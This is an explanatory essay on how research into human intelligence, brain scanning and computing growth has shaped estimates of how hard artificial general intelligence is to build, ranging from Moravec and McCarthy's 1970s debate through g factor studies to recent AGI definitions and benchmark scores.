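# How cognitive science, brain scanning and faster computers changed estimates of how hard general intelligence is to build

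## What makes general intelligence hard to build, and how brain research bears on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do. Researchers have been trying to build one since the 1950s, and for nearly as long they have tried to estimate how much work remains. These estimates, usually probability distributions over years, are called timelines. Since the 1970s, forecasters have often cited three advances as reasons to think AGI is closer or easier to build than it seemed: better knowledge of human intelligence and its parts, better instruments for observing brains, and exponential growth in computing power. Whether any of these helps depends on what makes AGI hard to build, which a student and his adviser at Stanford disagreed about.

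The student was Hans Moravec, who in the early 1970s was writing programs that judged depth from pairs of camera images. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that the mainframe he used, a PDP-10 that executed about a million instructions per second, was far too slow to do even this in real time, let alone the work of a whole nervous system. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers would do and that the field lacked theory, which he joked would take 2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins to supply.

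Moravec (1976) argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that computers were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems, and that this gap explained much of the field's disappointing progress. Researchers were looking for methods that needed little computation, which might not exist. Moravec compared them to people trying to design the ideal aircraft from first principles. Flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" without enough power for the aircraft's weight, but with enough power a shingle will fly, and the design can be refined later.

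McCarthy's reply survives as a file of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas then current would yield human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster, a thousand times the speedup Moravec had asked for. Yet he thought the machines of the day could reach it if programmed well enough. He also proposed a way to test whether vision lacked only speed. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 needed about 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, to process one large picture fully, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed was all that was missing, a slow but complete demonstration should have been possible at once.

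In 1976 nobody had a vision program that worked but ran too slowly. That is good evidence that computer vision lacked something besides speed, but weaker evidence that speed didn't matter, because a researcher who waits two days for each picture can try very few methods. Moravec wanted faster machines largely so that researchers could experiment. They could then test methods that had needed too much computation, and the results would suggest better ones. McCarthy partly agreed, writing that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power".

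Neither McCarthy nor Moravec changed his view much afterwards. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still held that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He saw heavy computation as a symptom of not knowing how. Human chess players break a position into parts and analyse them separately. The programs of the time did not, and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion, made up for this with many millions of times as much computation. Moravec, in *ripples and puddles*, conceded that missing concepts might be the whole problem in reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second. No one has written a program that would prove McCarthy right about the old machines, though this does not prove him wrong.

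### Three unknowns

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay that takes the form of imaginary conversations with Moravec and later forecasters, makes the date of AGI depend on three things: the computing power available over time, the progress of knowledge about cognition and algorithms, and the amount of computing power that AGI needs at any given level of that knowledge. The split fits on one line. AGI becomes feasible at the first time t when

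C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Here C is the computing power available to the people trying to build AGI, K is what they know about how cognition works, and R is the computing power required, which falls as K rises. Moravec's 1976 essay gives a small example of how more thought by the designer can reduce the work left to the machine. A vision routine in interpreted Lisp, a convenient programming language, needed 10 to 100 times as many computers as the same routine in hand-tuned machine code, and purpose-built circuits needed far less hardware.

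In these terms, Moravec and McCarthy agreed about 1976 more than they seemed to, since both thought that C fell short of R. Moravec wanted to raise C a million-fold, while McCarthy wanted to raise K until a PDP-10 could meet R. McCarthy suspected that, with K at its 1976 level, even a billion-fold increase in C might not be enough.

C, the computing power available to AI researchers, is the only one of the three unknowns that is easy to graph. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and a machine's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s). The computing power researchers have can lag far behind the state of the art. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, plotted computing power per unit of cost doubling every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s and every year by the late 1990s. Over several of those decades, the machines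 in AI and robotics laboratories stayed at about a million instructions per second because the laboratories bought cheaper computers rather than faster ones.

K is harder to measure. The nearest thing to a gauge is algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose that since some reference year better algorithms have cut the requirement by a factor A(t), so that R(K(t)) = R₀/A(t), where R₀ is what AGI would have needed with that year's knowledge. The condition then becomes

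C(t) × A(t) ≥ R₀

and the left-hand side is what forecasters call effective compute: compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. Researchers can estimate A from tasks that machines already perform. They cannot read R₀ off the same data, because nobody can measure the cost of a system that nobody has built.

Yudkowsky thinks "we know almost nothing" about the remaining quantity, R. Forecasters have often estimated it using a biological anchor, a figure taken from biology, such as the brain's own FLOP/s. Yudkowsky objects that the computation a brain uses need not match what a machine built on quite different knowledge would require. The best-known recent attempt, by Ajeya Cotra, produced a forecast centred on the 2050s, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges no longer plausible.

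R could be lower than the brain's figure. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a chip performs sequential steps enormously faster. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parallel ones by taking their steps in turn, but the reverse is not possible in general. Some work that takes a brain a vast number of operations should therefore take a chip only a few. Yudkowsky considers this too obvious to hedge, and it is hard to fault as a claim about what is possible in principle. But it doesn't establish how much K a designer needs to achieve the reduction, and at low K, R could just as easily be far above the brain's figure.

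The terms of the condition also depend on each other. Moravec later described the growing computer in his plan for a machine of brain-like power as a platform on which to evolve the algorithms, which makes C a means of raising K. Machine learning works on a similar principle. Programmers let a computer adjust a very large set of numbers until its outputs fit examples or earn a high score, instead of writing out how to do the task. This process produces much of what a programmer would otherwise have had to know. Forecasters therefore distinguish training compute, the total FLOP spent to produce a system by machine learning, from running compute, the FLOP/s needed to operate the finished system. Moravec and McCarthy argued almost entirely about running compute, but a builder who relies on machine learning has to meet the condition for both.

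### Which unknown each advance moves

A human brain has somewhat under 100 billion neurons. These cells take in signals from other cells and, when sufficiently excited, send a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre. The spike reaches other neurons across junctions called synapses, whose strength changes with use. Most neuroscientists think learning depends heavily on those changes. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, handles much of perception, language and planning.

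Cognitive science mostly works a level above all this. Psychologists set people tasks and infer what the mind must be doing from their errors, reaction times and patterns of scores. One of their oldest findings is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The statistical factor behind that tendency is called the general factor, or g. Such results can only act on K. A designer can learn from them which abilities a general intelligence has and perhaps how they divide up, and if the designer can turn that into a program, R falls.

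McCarthy's *From Here to Human-Level AI* describes two routes to human-level AI. One is to understand the human intellect well enough to simulate it, and the other is to understand the problems the world presents and write programs to solve them, regardless of how the brain works. McCarthy doubted that the first route was quicker, though he expected both to succeed eventually. He called it a race, but by 2007 he thought that both racers "seem to be walking" because progress was slow.

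Brain scanning is supposed to speed up efforts to build AI by studying the brain. Positron emission tomography, an older technique, had shown which areas of the brain burn more glucose during mental arithmetic. McCarthy wrote that this would help people build AI only once they could observe what happens inside those areas during the arithmetic. Better scanners have not removed this difficulty. The most common method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), tracks blood oxygen in the living brain as a sign of neural activity. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give fMRI little space in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* because it cannot resolve individual neurons or single spikes. To observe those, researchers insert electrodes into the tissue, or add fluorescent indicators and watch through a microscope.

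Mapping the brain's wiring requires another procedure, which can only be done on a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. As Zanichelli and colleagues point out, electron microscopy records little about the molecules at each synapse, which help set how strongly one neuron drives the next. A connectome therefore lacks most of the information about the strength of the connections it maps.

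A more radical use of scanning might be to copy a brain without first understanding how it works. The field distinguishes a brain simulation, which reproduces a brain's outputs whether or not it works the same way inside, from a brain emulation, which reproduces them by the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer would find the memory or report that there was none.

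Copying the brain requires almost no knowledge of cognition but thorough knowledge of neurons. It tends to raise R, the computing power required, because people who do not know which details matter have to keep them all. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates the computing power needed per neuron. A very simple model neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. A model that tracks the cell's electrical behaviour realistically takes 1.2 million, and one that also divides the cell into many compartments takes a thousand to ten thousand times more. Models that treat groups of neurons as units could need a hundred to a thousand times less than the simple neuron. These estimates span about ten orders of magnitude for the same piece of brain. Zanichelli and colleagues list which biological details an emulation needs as an open question, so nobody yet knows which estimate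 applies.

Faster chips affect C directly. They also make advances in cognitive science and brain scanning easier to use, because running a brain model and tracing a connectome both take a lot of computation.

Together, the three make a case that looks stronger than any of its parts. *Intelligence explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) makes this combined case in reviewing the evidence for a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. The accelerators it lists include more hardware, better algorithms, massive datasets, progress in psychology and neuroscience, faster science in general, and the rewards for whoever gets there first. Hardware raises C, and most of the others raise K or let data and money substitute for it. The list supports the view that the gap is closing, but it doesn't measure R, so the width of the gap remains unknown and a reader who accepts every item could still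 expect AGI in ten years or in a hundred.

### What the existence of brains proves

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible on a finite machine that fits inside a skull. If B is the number of FLOP/s that suffices to do what a human brain does, then some way of organising computation produces general intelligence at B FLOP/s, and for people who fully understood that way, R would be no higher than B. Moravec went further in his 1976 essay, concluding that the existence of several intelligent animals should give engineers "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order", just as birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued similarly that evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, and that if evolution can do it, people can probably do it too, before long.

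Shulman and Bostrom pointed out a problem with inferring from our own existence that intelligence is easy to evolve. Workable designs for intelligence might be common and reachable through a smooth path of small improvements, so that intelligence evolves on most planets with life. Or they might be so rare that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In either case, everyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so we cannot infer the difficulty from our own existence taken at face value.

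How much of the argument holds up depends partly on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Some philosophers accept the Self-Indication Assumption, under which finding oneself alive is evidence for theories on which many observers exist. This assumption favors the view that intelligence evolves easily with almost no need for biological evidence, and many people think that reaches the conclusion too easily. Under the rival Self-Sampling Assumption, each of us should reason as if we were a random member of the observers who actually exist. This doesn't favor a theory just because it implies more observers, so anyone who adopts it has to look to the biological record.

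The evolutionary record is fairly encouraging. A selection effect guarantees that one lineage of observers evolved on any planet where the question comes up, but it doesn't guarantee that other lineages there, such as crows, also became intelligent. Moravec's 1976 essay describes a film in which an octopus, after failing for a long while to get at a lobster in a corked fishbowl, finally wraps its tentacles round the bowl and cork and pulls. The essay also reports that birds manage some kinds of learning better than all mammals except the higher primates, using forebrain regions that mammals do not have. If several lineages separately evolved elaborate cognition, starting from very simple nervous systems, that part of the process was probably not extremely hard.

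The timing of evolution is further evidence of how hard intelligence is to build. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson modelled evolution as a series of very unlikely steps. On planets that complete all the steps while still habitable, the steps are roughly evenly spaced, and the habitable time remaining is about as long as one of the gaps between them. Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left after some four billion years of evolution, which leaves room for only a handful of such steps. The spacing also means that more than one is unlikely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. An extremely unlikely step could still have happened earlier, such as the evolution of the first nervous system, but that might not make intelligence harder to engineer, since electronics already provides a substitute for nerve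 cells.

Even if intelligence evolved easily, engineers may find it hard to build. Shulman and Bostrom note that moving from easy evolution to easy engineering depends on optimism about human ingenuity, which needs separate support. McCarthy's 1976 notes offer a little, arguing that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution", so engineers can try things that natural selection could not. The alternative is to repeat evolution's search by brute force, letting simulated creatures evolve in a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16, and another century of growth at the usual rate would not close the gap. A sensible engineer would skip most of what evolution selected for, such as immune systems, but Shulman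 and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

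## Experiments on human general intelligence and its parts

The evolutionary record doesn't settle how much a designer would have to know. If human intelligence comes from one general mechanism, a research group might find it in a few productive years and then need only enough computing power to run it. If it comes from hundreds of specialized parts that evolved for separate jobs, engineers have far more to discover, and K, their knowledge of cognition, has to rise much further before their computing power is enough. Psychologists have gathered evidence on this question for more than a century, though mostly to measure people rather than to build machines.

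### How g comes out of test scores

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical ability and their skill at telling pitches apart. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for pitch and music. A correlation of 0 means that one score does not help to predict the other, and 1 means that it predicts the other exactly. Spearman proposed that each of the six measures depended on a single general ability, g, and on an ability specific to that measure. Nearly all later test batteries have shown the same pattern of positive correlations, and g typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people's scores.

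The arithmetic is short. Give each test i a loading λᵢ, its correlation with g, and suppose that the tests have nothing else in common. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings:

rᵢⱼ = λᵢ × λⱼ

Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and copying patterns with blocks. Vocabulary correlates 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with blocks, and arithmetic correlates 0.42 with blocks. Vocabulary's squared loading on g is the product of its two correlations divided by the third, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. The same calculation gives loadings of 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for blocks. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that g accounts for. The average share here is about half, much as in real test batteries.

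Most sets of three positive correlations will fit this model, so checking it requires a fourth test. Suppose that in the fourth test people rotate shapes in their heads, and that its loading is 0.5. If the tests share only g, mental rotation should correlate 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 with blocks. Real spatial tests tend to correlate more strongly than that, because people who are good with shapes have an advantage on both. Cyril Burt and others found correlations higher than g predicted early on, and Spearman's successors had to add factors for groups of similar tests.

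The usual model of human cognitive abilities today is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), which merges two earlier models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version, which has the general factor, g, at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (used on unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge, short-term memory, visual processing, speed, smell and touch. The merger hides a disagreement about g. John Carroll put it at the top, while Raymond Cattell and John Horn stopped at the broad abilities and saw no need for a single factor above them.

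### One factor without one mechanism

Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman, showed that the correlations behind g could arise in a mind with no general-purpose mechanism. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small processes, and people differ independently in how well each one works. The vocabulary test draws on 640 of them at random, arithmetic on 490 and blocks on 360. Vocabulary and arithmetic will then share about 314 processes (0.64 × 0.49 × 1,000). Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of 640 × 490, which is 560, and 314 / 560 = 0.56. The other pairs come out at 0.48 and 0.42. These match the correlations in the example above to the second decimal, so factor analysis of them cannot show whether the mind has a general-purpose mechanism or only many small processes.

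Han van der Maas and colleagues offered another explanation in 2006, which they called mutualism. Abilities may start out unrelated and help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary reads more easily, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. In the simplest case, two abilities settle at levels x₁ and x₂, where b₁ and b₂ are the levels each would reach alone and m is the strength of the help:

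x₁ = b₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = b₂ + m·x₁

If b₁ and b₂ vary independently and by the same amount from person to person, the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 2m / (1 + m²). When m = 0.3, the correlation is 0.55, which is again about what a psychologist would expect from two ordinary tests.

The process overlap theory of Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway is a more recent relative of Thomson's idea. It gives a special role to executive functions, the processes that direct attention and hold goals in mind, because they take part in very many tasks. On this view, g summarises the correlations and causes nothing. *Overemphasized “g”* draws on this theory to argue that the brain processes behind the broad abilities may be easier to study, and more interesting, than whatever lies behind g.

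Even if g had a single cause, that cause need not be what makes people intelligent. Factor analysis works only on differences between people, so a learning mechanism that worked equally well in everybody would not show up in g. Similarly, runners need legs, but the number of legs cannot explain who wins, because nearly every runner has two. The cause that does vary could be something mundane that affects several different mechanisms, just as a drop in voltage dims the lamps and slows the fan in a house even though lamps and fans work differently.

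The source of differences in test scores is easier to see in language models than in people. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) gathered the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found positive correlations and a general factor, as in people. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor. Models differ in size and training, and these differences raise or lower many scores together. Knowing this helps someone trying to build AGI decide what to increase, but it would not have taught anyone how to build the first language model.

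### Looking for g in the brain

Rex Jung and Richard Haier (2007) reviewed 37 imaging studies, with 1,557 participants, to identify where brain activity or the amount of tissue correlated with test scores. These correlations appeared most often in the frontal lobes and the parietal lobes behind them. In their parieto-frontal integration theory, areas at the back and sides of the brain process sights and sounds, parietal areas build abstractions from them, frontal areas test possible answers, and bundles of nerve fibres pass signals between these areas. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* similarly concludes that intelligence does not depend on a single region. It links fluid reasoning mainly to frontal and parietal areas, acquired knowledge to the temporal lobes, and processing speed to the condition of the fibres.

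In 2000 John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and colleagues scanned people while they worked on puzzles that load heavily on g and on matched puzzles that load weakly on it. The high-g puzzles produced more activity in much the same part of the frontal lobes whether they used words or shapes. Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher (2013) later used seven quite different tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations, each in an easy and a hard version. Within the same individuals, the same frontal and parietal areas were more active during the hard versions. Duncan calls these areas the multiple-demand network. This shared response is the best imaging evidence for something general in the brain. But a network that becomes more active whenever a task gets hard may be coordinating specialised regions elsewhere, and in that case a designer would still need to build counterparts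 to those regions.

A region can be active without being necessary, so researchers also study patients with brain damage. Jan Gläscher and colleagues (2010) mapped the injuries of 241 patients and compared them with their g scores, derived from a standard intelligence test. Low g was associated with damage to a limited set of frontal and parietal areas and to the fibres connecting them. In a study of 80 patients published the same year, Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues reported that the volume of damage inside the multiple-demand network predicted loss of fluid intelligence, but damage outside it did not.

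Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*. They gave a hard matrix-reasoning test to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and to 165 healthy people. Only patients with frontal damage did badly, especially those with damage on the right, whether or not the damage reached the multiple-demand network. Lesion maps can also mix general intelligence (g) with specific abilities, because a patient may fail a naming test after losing either words in particular or some g. Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026) examine this influence of g on lesion maps in *Cognition disconnected*. The studies have little in common beyond showing that frontal damage often hurts reasoning.

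Adam Hampshire and colleagues tried to split g into parts in *Fractionating Human Intelligence* (2012). About 44,600 people took twelve short tests on a website, and 16 others did the tests in an fMRI scanner. The scans separated the multiple-demand areas into one network for short-term memory and another for reasoning, and the online scores gave matching factors, plus a verbal one. Most tests used more than one network, and they concluded that this overlap largely produces g. That would make their result a version of Thomson's theory, with three large processes instead of a thousand small ones. Critics, including Haier, objected that 16 scans were too few to support a claim about everyone's brain. Michael Ashton and colleagues reanalysed the online correlations and found that a model with g at the top fitted them better.

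### How large the samples have to be

A sample of sixteen was not unusual for brain imaging, where Scott Marek and colleagues (2022) found that the typical study had 25 people. With 25 people, a true correlation of 0.1 can easily be measured as anything from about −0.3 to 0.5, so a striking link in a small study is often due to chance. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek and colleagues pooled data on some 50,000 people and correlated many brain measures with mental abilities and psychiatric symptoms. The median correlation was around 0.01 and the largest that replicated was 0.16, so they concluded that such research needs thousands of participants. Others have replied that hundreds can be enough for methods that combine many brain measures into one prediction. Duncan's kind of experiment avoids the problem because it compares hard and easy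 tasks within the same brain instead of relying on differences between people.

Research on brain networks and intelligence supports Marek. Hearne, Mattingley and Cocchi (2016), in *Functional brain networks related to individual differences in human intelligence at rest*, scanned 317 people at rest. Higher intelligence scores were associated with interactions between the fronto-parietal network and the default-mode network, a group of regions most active when the mind wanders. Hilger, Ekman and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligence is associated with the modular structure of intrinsic brain networks*, studied 309 people. Intelligence was not associated with the number or size of the modules into which a brain's network divides, but it was associated with how particular regions connected within and between modules. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on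 graph theory* later tested related network measures in four separate data sets, with more than 2,000 people in total, and found no region that was linked to g in all four.

Researchers have had more success predicting intelligence from brain scans than locating it in a particular part of the brain. *Choosing explanation over performance* trained a computer model to predict test scores from the connections between brain regions in 806 adults, then checked the result on another 322. The model predicted general intelligence (g) best and fluid intelligence worst. It did about equally well with many different sets of connections from all over the brain, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that places g in a specific region. More recently, Joanna Moodie and colleagues pooled scans of more than 38,000 adults from three British cohorts and found that the strongest association between g and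 any patch of cortex was below 0.2.

*Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* gives correlations of 0.15 to 0.35 for the older imaging work, so those scans explained only about 2 to 12 percent of the variance in test scores. Even with a perfect map, a designer would know which regions matter but not what they compute. McCarthy had complained of this gap in the days of positron emission tomography.

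### A uniform cortex or inborn parts

The physical structure of the cortex is more direct evidence about the number of mechanisms. Vernon Mountcastle, an American physiologist, found in the 1950s that neurons stacked in a narrow vertical column of a cat's cortex respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. In a 1978 essay, he proposed that the whole cortex consists of such columns, all performing the same basic operation. On this view, visual cortex differs from auditory cortex mainly because its signals come from the eyes rather than the ears.

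Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT redirected signals from the eye to the auditory cortex in ferrets, which are born with their brains still at an early stage of wiring. In newborn animals, the researchers removed the usual targets of the fibres from the eye and cut the input from the ear to the auditory relay station. The visual fibres grew into the vacant relay, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex. Neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles and formed a map of those angles, as neurons in visual cortex do. In a further experiment, published in 2000, ferrets with one rewired hemisphere learned to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. The researchers showed the lights only to the normal hemisphere during this training. When the rewired hemisphere first received a light, the animals mostly went to the light spout, so they apparently saw it.

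Similar evidence comes from people blind from an early age, whose visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. Briefly disrupting it with a magnetic pulse makes them misread. The genome is also too small to specify each synapse individually. It holds at most about 775 megabytes (some 3.1 billion letters at two bits each), while a brain has on the order of a hundred trillion synapses, so genes must rely on rules used over and over.

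But the rewired ferrets did not develop normal vision. Their map of angles was less orderly than in real visual cortex and their eyesight was blurrier, so auditory cortex must already have differed from visual cortex before it received visual input. The cortex also varies in structure. In primates, the main visual area has far more neurons per unit of surface than most other areas, motor cortex almost lacks one of the usual six layers, and prefrontal neurons receive many times as many synapses as visual ones. Without knowing what the cortex computes, nobody can decide whether these areas use different mechanisms or the same mechanism with different settings. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador has also reversed the argument from the genome's small size, pointing out that many animals walk, hide or hunt within hours of birth, so a small genome can evidently encode a good deal of competence.

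Experiments on babies suggest that people may be born with some knowledge of objects and number. Karen Wynn (1992) showed five-month-olds a doll, raised a screen in front of it, and let them see her place a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the babies looked longer if only one doll was there, as if they had expected two. Véronique Izard and colleagues (2009) played runs of 4 or 12 syllables to newborns, a few days old at most, who then looked longer at pictures with the matching number of objects. Elizabeth Spelke, who worked on the newborn study, argues from such results that humans start life with several systems of core knowledge, for objects, agents, number and space. Looking time is an indirect measure, and five-month-olds could have learned a lot about objects from experience, though this is a less likely explanation for the newborns' results.

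### What each side concludes about difficulty

People who think the cortex is uniform tend to think AGI is easier to build than it looks. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, used to cite the ferret experiments in lectures to support the hope that one learning algorithm could do most of what the brain does. In 2012 the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the cortex as some 300 million copies of one pattern recogniser and took the repetition as a sign that engineers could master it. This did not change his forecast that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, which he had already been making for more than a decade.

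The economist Robin Hanson came to the opposite conclusion from much the same literature. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces his argument against people who expect a small team to find one powerful design for AI and overtake the world in days or months. Those people cite the common factor in IQ scores as a sign that such a design exists. One of Hanson's fifteen replies, citing Hampshire's experiment, is that many distinct modules contribute to each task, which would explain the factor without any master design. Hanson also compares brains to cities and ecosystems, where architecture matters less than "a mass of capable detail". Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that Hanson's citations often give less support than the wording suggests, and Hampshire's contested result is an example.

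Brenden Lake, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues (2017) drew a milder lesson from the research on babies. They argued that to learn as quickly as children, machines need an early grasp of objects and other minds, whether engineers build it in or the machines learn it. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, combines the two positions. He argues that most of the human brain learns from scratch by fairly uniform methods, while a small remainder in the brainstem and hypothalamus contains many inborn circuits that set drives and direct attention. If so, the methods behind thinking may be simple enough for researchers to discover, and much of the intricate remainder may serve needs specific to animals.

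AI has since become evidence in those arguments. The transformer, a network design from 2017 that repeats one kind of layer many times, now handles text, images and sound, though nobody built in core knowledge of objects or number. One general learner can therefore acquire a very wide range of skills without engineers first having to discover hundreds of inborn parts. But it needs far more data than a child does. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while a large language model trains on trillions. Inborn parts may be what lets the child learn from so little, in which case they affect how efficient a learner is more than whether AGI is possible. The success of transformers doesn't settle whether the cortex is uniform, since the two are different systems.

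### Human ability theory as a test for AI

Researchers have recently applied the ability hierarchy to AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". McGrew is one of the 33 co-authors. They use ten abilities based on the CHC broad abilities, excluding physical ones such as touch and movement, and give each 10 percent of the total score. They adapted psychological tests for people to measure each ability, and scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

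| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Recall a set of images | 2 | 4 |
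| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the shape that matches a rotated one | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; keep a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text quickly; react to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

One merit of the list is that psychologists settled its outline before anyone argued about language models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of competing definitions of AGI, notes this but does not count it in the definition's score. The audit gives the definition a high mark for breadth because the ten abilities are fixed before any system is tested, so nobody can later narrow the list to what a favoured system does well. It also notes that the choice of weights and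 the adaptation of the tests to machines are new and lack CHC's long record. The definition also leaves unclear whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

Equal weights drew the most criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system scoring 90 percent on speed and zero on long-term memory storage would earn 9 points for the two abilities, though a mind that retains nothing new is hardly general. Reynolds would weight abilities by how much the others depend on them and would test whether skills last from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the plain average because it lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because one of its scores is zero. The paper's own measure averages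 over a range of stricter and more lenient formulas and puts GPT-5 at 24 percent. The same ten scores can therefore put GPT-5 at more than half of AGI, a quarter of it or none of it, depending on the formula, and experiments on people don't determine which formula to use. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a rival scheme, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It also lists ten faculties, but draws them from cognitive science more broadly and includes attention, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social cognition. It proposes placing each system within the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults with a secondary education, taking the same tests under the same conditions. Existing tests did not cover enough of these faculties,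 so the paper illustrated the method with three imaginary systems. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public contest to write the missing tests. By design, the framework does not assess how a system gets its answers, so a high score would not show whether the system has ten parts or one.

### Whether an uneven profile shows missing parts

When a patient can no longer form new memories but still reasons well, a neurologist infers that memory depends on a part of the brain that reasoning doesn't need. Hendrycks and colleagues reason about GPT-5 in a similar way. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components and call several of GPT-5's components "highly defective".

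The zeros in the table have different causes, however. GPT-4 scored zero for hearing because it had no sound input. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) judged how big an advance it would take to fix each of GPT-5's weaknesses. (Adam Khoja is a co-author of the definition.) A small startup was already doing much better at audio, so they thought large companies lagged because they had given it low priority. Some reasoning failures seemed to them to be problems with vision, because leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices, a classic pattern-completion test, when they received the patterns as text instead of pictures. Spatial skill was improving without any new idea. On one benchmark, GPT-4o had scored 43.8 percent and GPT-5 scored 70.8, compared with a human average of 88.9.

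Long-term storage was the one exception. A model's internal numbers stay fixed after training, so it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone feeds the record back in. Khoja and Hiscott thought solving this would take a breakthrough, though one no larger than the step to reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a public model would score above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a note on a later repost of Khoja and Hiscott's essay, Khoja reported being more confident in those figures after seeing newer models. Research on human abilities contributed directly to this timeline by supplying the list of what remained to be done, while the estimates of how hard each item would be came from observing AI.

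In August 2026, the definition's official page still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Results on single abilities have advanced much further. Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test whether a solver can infer an unfamiliar rule, under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 lost three points. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the puzzles, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 percent on the second version. It listed the model at 100 percent on the third version, which consists of small games without instructions, with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

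Weaker models' scores in the same table show why a list of human abilities may fit machines badly. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on the second version and 2.55 percent on the third. People's scores on two tests of fluid reasoning correlate closely enough that psychologists can treat the tests as measures of one ability. A gap like Inkling's would be extraordinary in a person, so a machine's good score on one test of an ability is much weaker evidence about the rest of that ability than a person's would be.

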